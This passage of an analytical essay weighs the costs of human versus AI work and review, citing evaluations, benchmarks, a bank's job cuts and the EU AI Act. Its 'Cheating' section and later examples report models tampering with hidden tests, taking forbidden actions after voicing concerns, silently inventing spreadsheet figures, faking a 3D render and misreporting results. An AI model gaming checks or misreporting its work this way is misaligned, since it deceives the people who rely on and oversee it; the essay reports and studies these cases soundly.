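| Average number of errors | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 10 errors | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 5% |

The average number of mistakes is the same, and on most days the rule makes fewer. But the insurer can budget more easily for about five mistakes a day than for an occasional day on which everything goes wrong.

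Real faults mostly affect one kind of case, often an unusual one that the developers didn't think of. If the rule rejects every claim from people who live on houseboats, and they make 5% of the claims, the error rate is again 5%, but the same people bear all the errors and applying again won't help them. Clerks would have paid some of them. The insurer may also miss the fault. If houseboats make up only 1 claim in 1,000, an auditor who checks 50 random claims has a 5% chance of seeing at least one.

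Different people's errors also partly cancel when they estimate a number. If *n* people are each typically off by *σ*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average will typically be off by

*σ* × √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Suppose 100 people value a house and each is typically off by £10,000. If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), the average will typically be off by only £1,000. But people share some misconceptions, and if the correlation between their errors is *ρ* = 0.2, the average will be off by about £4,600. A hundred copies of a model that always overlooks the flood risk will make nearly the same error (*ρ* close to 1), so averaging their answers barely reduces it.

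One advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction repairs every copy of the system, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once. Waymo, for example, could recall 3,800 cars to fix the same problem.

A machine can make more mistakes than a person even with a lower error rate, because it works faster. Mario Zechner, who built a framework for coding agents, argues in an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that people can add only so many mistakes to a program in a day, because they write slowly. A programmer who writes 100 lines and gets 2% of them wrong makes two errors, while agents that write 20,000 lines with a quarter of that error rate make 100. Zechner wants developers to generate only as much code as they can review. Willison agrees about the danger but doubts Zechner's other suggestion, that people should write the most important parts by hand.

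### Cheating

AI agents sometimes get a task marked as done without doing it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task, and in another it planted code to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

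GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary office work.

Cheating also makes AI look better at long tasks than it is. Metavert notes that in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An employer who counts only finished jobs could overestimate an agent in the same way.

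Measured rates can also be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of its security tests, and warns that this monitor may have missed some cases. Every model tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. AISI also warns that more capable models could find more harmful and less detectable ways to cheat, even if they cheat no more often.

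If one copy of a model fakes results, it is sensible to assume that every other copy does too. People also cheat at work, but a manager who catches one clerk faking results doesn't have to assume the same of every other clerk.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly have several agents share a job, as people do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that these agents often check less than one agent working alone does, although in principle they could catch one another's mistakes.

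In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, brought the average cost to $1,445.

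The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

A program that misses more cases also saves money, so a lower score here isn't simply a mistake. But in the teams, each agent finished its own part and none took charge of the whole. The records show that teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences account for 84% of the gap between the two.

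Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and they first studied it in people. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

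The result is less clear for agents that built a program to recommend news articles. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, only 3 points, and the lack of checking explained less of the difference. All five were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

### Can a second AI replace the human checker?

A second AI can read everything the first one writes, at any speed and without approval fatigue. How many errors it catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

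Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a second AI checks its work. Neither model can recognise 200 of the errors, but the second catches 90% of the other 300. A person catches only half of the errors in each group.

| Checking | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| One AI, if it had no shared blind spot | 50 |
| One AI with the shared blind spot | 230 |
| Two AIs with the shared blind spot | 203 |
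| One AI with the shared blind spot, then a person | 115 |

The person is a much worse checker than the AI but removes more than four times as many of the remaining errors as a second AI checker would, because the person's mistakes differ from the AI's. This comparison doesn't count the right answers that the person makes wrong. After the first AI check, 9,770 answers are right, and a person who wrongly changes more than about 1.2% of them will add more errors than they remove. The reviewer in the earlier break-even example, who wrongly changed 5%, would be well above that limit.

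An employer could also look for a second AI that misses different errors, such as by using another company's model, as Vaccaro and colleagues did to check their own agents' work. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that this helps less than one might hope. It would be better to plant errors of many kinds and measure which ones each checker misses.

AI checkers may also be weakest at the judgements employers most want a person to make. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new tests that include such work. Models had to score philosophical arguments, which is a kind of checking, and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the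 designs useful.

When a task has a definite answer, ordinary software may check it better than a person or a language model. Software can run a program's tests or compare an invoice with the order, and it shares none of the model's blind spots. But it can only check what somebody has specified, and it is unreliable if the agent can tamper with it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's tests. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a score.

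## When does better performance justify automating the work?

Checking an AI's work is worth paying for only if it catches errors that would have cost more than the checking. An employer choosing between a person, an AI and both together therefore needs to know what errors and delays cost, as well as which option is most accurate.

### Comparing the costs

For each arrangement, the average cost of a task is

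*w* + *pL* + *D*

where *w* is the cost of labour or computing, *p* is the error rate, *L* is the cost of an average error and *D* is the cost of delay.

Suppose an insurer is considering automating two jobs. The first is sending each customer's email to the right department. A mistake costs $10 because someone has to forward the email and apologise. The second is deciding whether a policy covers a claim, and a mistake there costs $1,000. The table uses the same invented wages, error rates and delays for both jobs, so only the cost of a mistake differs.

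| | Labour or computing | Error rate | Delay | Total per email | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $5.00 | 4% | $0.50 | $5.90 | $45.50 |
| AI alone | $0.20 | 5% | $0 | $0.70 | $50.20 |
| AI with a person reviewing | $3.20 | 2% | $0.50 | $3.90 | $23.70 |

The AI makes more mistakes than the person but is still by far the cheapest way to sort emails. It saves $5.30 per email in wages and delay, and its extra mistakes cost only 10 cents. For claims, adding a reviewer to the AI costs $3.50 and prevents $30 worth of errors.

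With these numbers, AI alone is the best choice as long as an average error costs less than about $117. If a newer model cut the AI's error rate to 3% and the error rate after review stayed at 2%, that threshold would rise to $350. If the AI became so accurate that the reviewer added more errors than they removed, as the break-even rule predicts, review would not be worth paying for, however much an error cost.

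Computing can cost more than 20 cents. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges outside developers. That is about half a million dollars over a working year. The formula also leaves out the cost of installing and testing a system. If that cost the insurer $200,000, the AI would have to sort about 38,500 emails to recover it.

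The result also depends on who pays for the errors. A wrongly refused claim may cost the customer $1,000 but the insurer only $100, because many customers don't complain. Counting only its own costs, the insurer spends $5.20 per claim with AI alone and $5.70 with review, so it will drop the reviewer, even though review would save the insurer and its customers a combined $26.50 per claim. An employer can therefore save money by automating even when the work gets worse, unless the law or its customers make it pay for its mistakes.

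### Rare, very large losses

Now suppose that the AI files a court notice as junk once in every 100,000 emails, causing the insurer to miss a deadline and lose $1 million, and that a person would never make this mistake. The mistake adds an average of $10 per email, so AI alone now costs $10.70 per email, compared with $5.90 for the person.

A reviewer who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would cut the cost to $4.90 and make review the best arrangement. But people often miss things they rarely see. If the reviewer caught fewer than eight in ten, the insurer would do better to have a person sort the emails without the AI. A simple filter that sends anything from a court to a person might be better than either.

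The insurer probably wouldn't discover the problem in a trial, because a test on 10,000 emails has a 90% chance of including no such mistakes. A large insurer can treat a $1 million loss as a cost of $10 per email, but the same loss might bankrupt a small firm, in which case the firm shouldn't choose by average cost.

### Freelancers and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured the speed, cost and quality of work by 48 freelancers and four AI agent set-ups on 16 tasks, including analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. On tasks that both groups completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two of the agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

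But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. If that means about 40 more failures in every 100 tasks, the more expensive agent's saving of $22.40 per task disappears once each failure costs the employer more than $56.

An unnoticed failure can easily cost that much. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched the web for others to use instead. These agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. The failure rates may have changed since then, but the need to check for such failures is less likely to have changed.

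Freelancers who chose to use AI for single steps worked 24% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who handed over the whole task worked 18% slower, partly because they had to check and fix the result. The slowdown seems to rest on only about three people, who may also have been less skilled, so the evidence for it is weak. In one case, an agent got stuck looking for the right files, so a person found them and the agent did the analysis. Together they took 69% less time than a person working alone.

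### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests give very different impressions of how much work AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, for which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared a person's work with an AI's without knowing which was which.

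*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 projects, including 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements. Freelancers had already done most of these projects for pay. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
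| What counts as success | Expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Client would accept the AI's work |
| Best model in the first results | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it failed almost every freelance project. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many of the freelance projects require visual design and specialised software, which AI handles less well.

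Both scores have kept rising. The highest Remote Labor Index score that the Center for AI Safety reports is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor to GDPval, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

What these scores are worth to an employer depends on how long it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an arrangement in which an expert tries the AI first and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. If checking takes *R* hours, the task takes a person *H* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the expert will spend an average of

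*R* + (1 − *q*)*H*

hours. This saves time only if *q* is greater than *R*/*H*. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, the AI has to succeed at least one time in seven. At an 85% success rate, the expert's time falls from 7 hours to about 2.

The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If the AI succeeds 15.8% of the time and checking its work takes an hour, trying it first would save about 50 minutes on average, worth less than $20 at the freelancers' average rate. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, so the attempt could easily cost more than it saved. This could change quickly, as OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on a different test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. An employer could also use AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

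It would be hard to pick those projects by length. Among METR's software tasks, AI succeeds less often on those that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on freelance projects. Models could do some work, such as digital art, in minutes instead of the hours a person would need, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Having another AI check the work would save money but risks letting bad work through. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made a convincing picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and AI judges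 often can't use such programs reliably.

### How good is good enough?

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them, so the score doesn't mean that it could save 65% of the labour.

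In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, gave them too little room to answer, and reported the resulting failures as a finding about the models. The mistake left 22% of the runs with no output. To notice it, someone at Epoch would have had to understand the experiment, which could take nearly as long as running it. But Epoch has partly automated a simple charting task, which it dropped from the test because AI now usually gets it right on the first attempt. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of the standard for employees.

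For some tasks, automation is both more accurate and cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* describes a test by the AI recruiting firm Mercor, in which 12 licensed accountants worked through month-end accounts. They averaged 37% accuracy at an estimated cost of $10.35 per task. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in 20 attempts at $0.21 each. With only 20 attempts, its true error rate could be above 10%, but that would still be far below the accountants'. Mercor acknowledges that it chose highly structured tasks that suit AI.

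A test's designers can produce almost any score by choosing easier or harder work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) was designed to measure the most advanced models in 11 valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. Employers also don't appear to follow such scores closely. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of department and found a correlation of only 0.34 between how much a new model improved on their GDPval tasks and how much their use of advanced models grew. With so few departments, that correlation could be due to chance.

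### A bank that cut jobs too early

In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI system. It then reversed the decision and said the announcement had been an error. According to IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026), call volumes had not fallen as the bank expected. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* attributes the reversal to union pressure. Both probably played a part. The bank had counted the savings in wages before the workload had fallen.

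The reversal doesn't show that the work couldn't be automated. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. It also cites Bloomberg's report that hundreds of chat workers at a Johannesburg contractor lost their jobs as AI took over more of the conversations. The 45 employees whose jobs the bank restored were in Australia and had union support, so the different outcomes may reflect bargaining power as much as the quality of the software.

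A chatbot's high resolution rate does not prove that customers got what they needed, because customers who give up, like those who get a correct answer, end the conversation without speaking to an employee.

### What accuracy leaves out

An AI can answer a question correctly and still leave out something a good adviser would mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from a test of tax work. A woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly said that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could matter a great deal if the sale fell through. The answer would get full credit if it were marked only on the question she asked.

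The freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study also did useful things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones as well as laptops, but none of the agents did. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval gives the AI the full context, whereas at work people often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers supplied less context, performance fell. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

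Some customers want to deal with a person. If automation drives them away, an employer can include the lost business in the comparison. If one automated email in 200 lost the insurer a customer worth $600, that would add $3 to the cost of each email and wipe out nearly all of AI's advantage over review. Other customers would rather have an immediate answer at midnight, so an employer needs to measure how automation affects whether customers stay.

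Keeping people trained to take over also costs money. Suppose the insurer sorts 1,000 emails a day and saves $5,200 a day by using AI alone. It could keep five trained people at $300 a day each and still save $3,700. They could check samples of the system's work and, if it failed, sort about a third of the emails by hand. Dismissing them would save another $1,500 a day, but the insurer would not have them to sort emails during a long failure.

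An employer that automates work usually remains responsible for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, an employer can't always choose the cheapest arrangement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess loan applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it. Under the article, the overseer should also be aware of automation bias, although awareness alone doesn't prevent it.

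Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote identification, for example by face, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, a human on the loop can satisfy the law if they are competent and have the authority and time to step in. A bank that employed someone to watch thousands of loan decisions an hour would have trouble arguing that the oversight was effective.

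These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

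### Should the law require a person anyway?

Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors using it. If they are right, requiring a doctor's approval would make care worse. Requiring review can also waste money where errors are trivial. In the email example, the insurer would spend $3.50 reviewing each email to prevent 30 cents' worth of mistakes.

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) criticizes such rules for a different reason in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argues that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt bad software. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

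People can accept all the evidence on accuracy and still want a person to stay in charge. Someone who is refused asylum may want to be heard by a person who can understand their reasons, explain the decision and answer for it. More accurate software doesn't provide this. A patient may also refuse to let a machine choose their treatment, and doesn't have to prove that the doctor would choose better.

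These are good reasons, but they don't always support having a person approve each decision. A reviewer with a few seconds per case can't really answer for the result, and may take the blame for a system they had little power over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. Consent is a reason to give people a choice, and some will choose the AI, especially if it is cheaper or quicker.

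A right of appeal to a person would meet many of these concerns for less money. Suppose all of the insurer's errors are claims that the AI wrongly refuses, half of those customers appeal, and a person then corrects the mistake. If another 1.5% of customers appeal without good reason and each appeal costs $50, the average cost per claim is $27.20. That is much less than the $50.20 for AI alone, though slightly more than the $23.70 for reviewing every claim. Anyone who wants a hearing gets one, but wrongly refused customers who don't appeal still lose $1,000 each, and they may well be the people least able to recognise the mistake.
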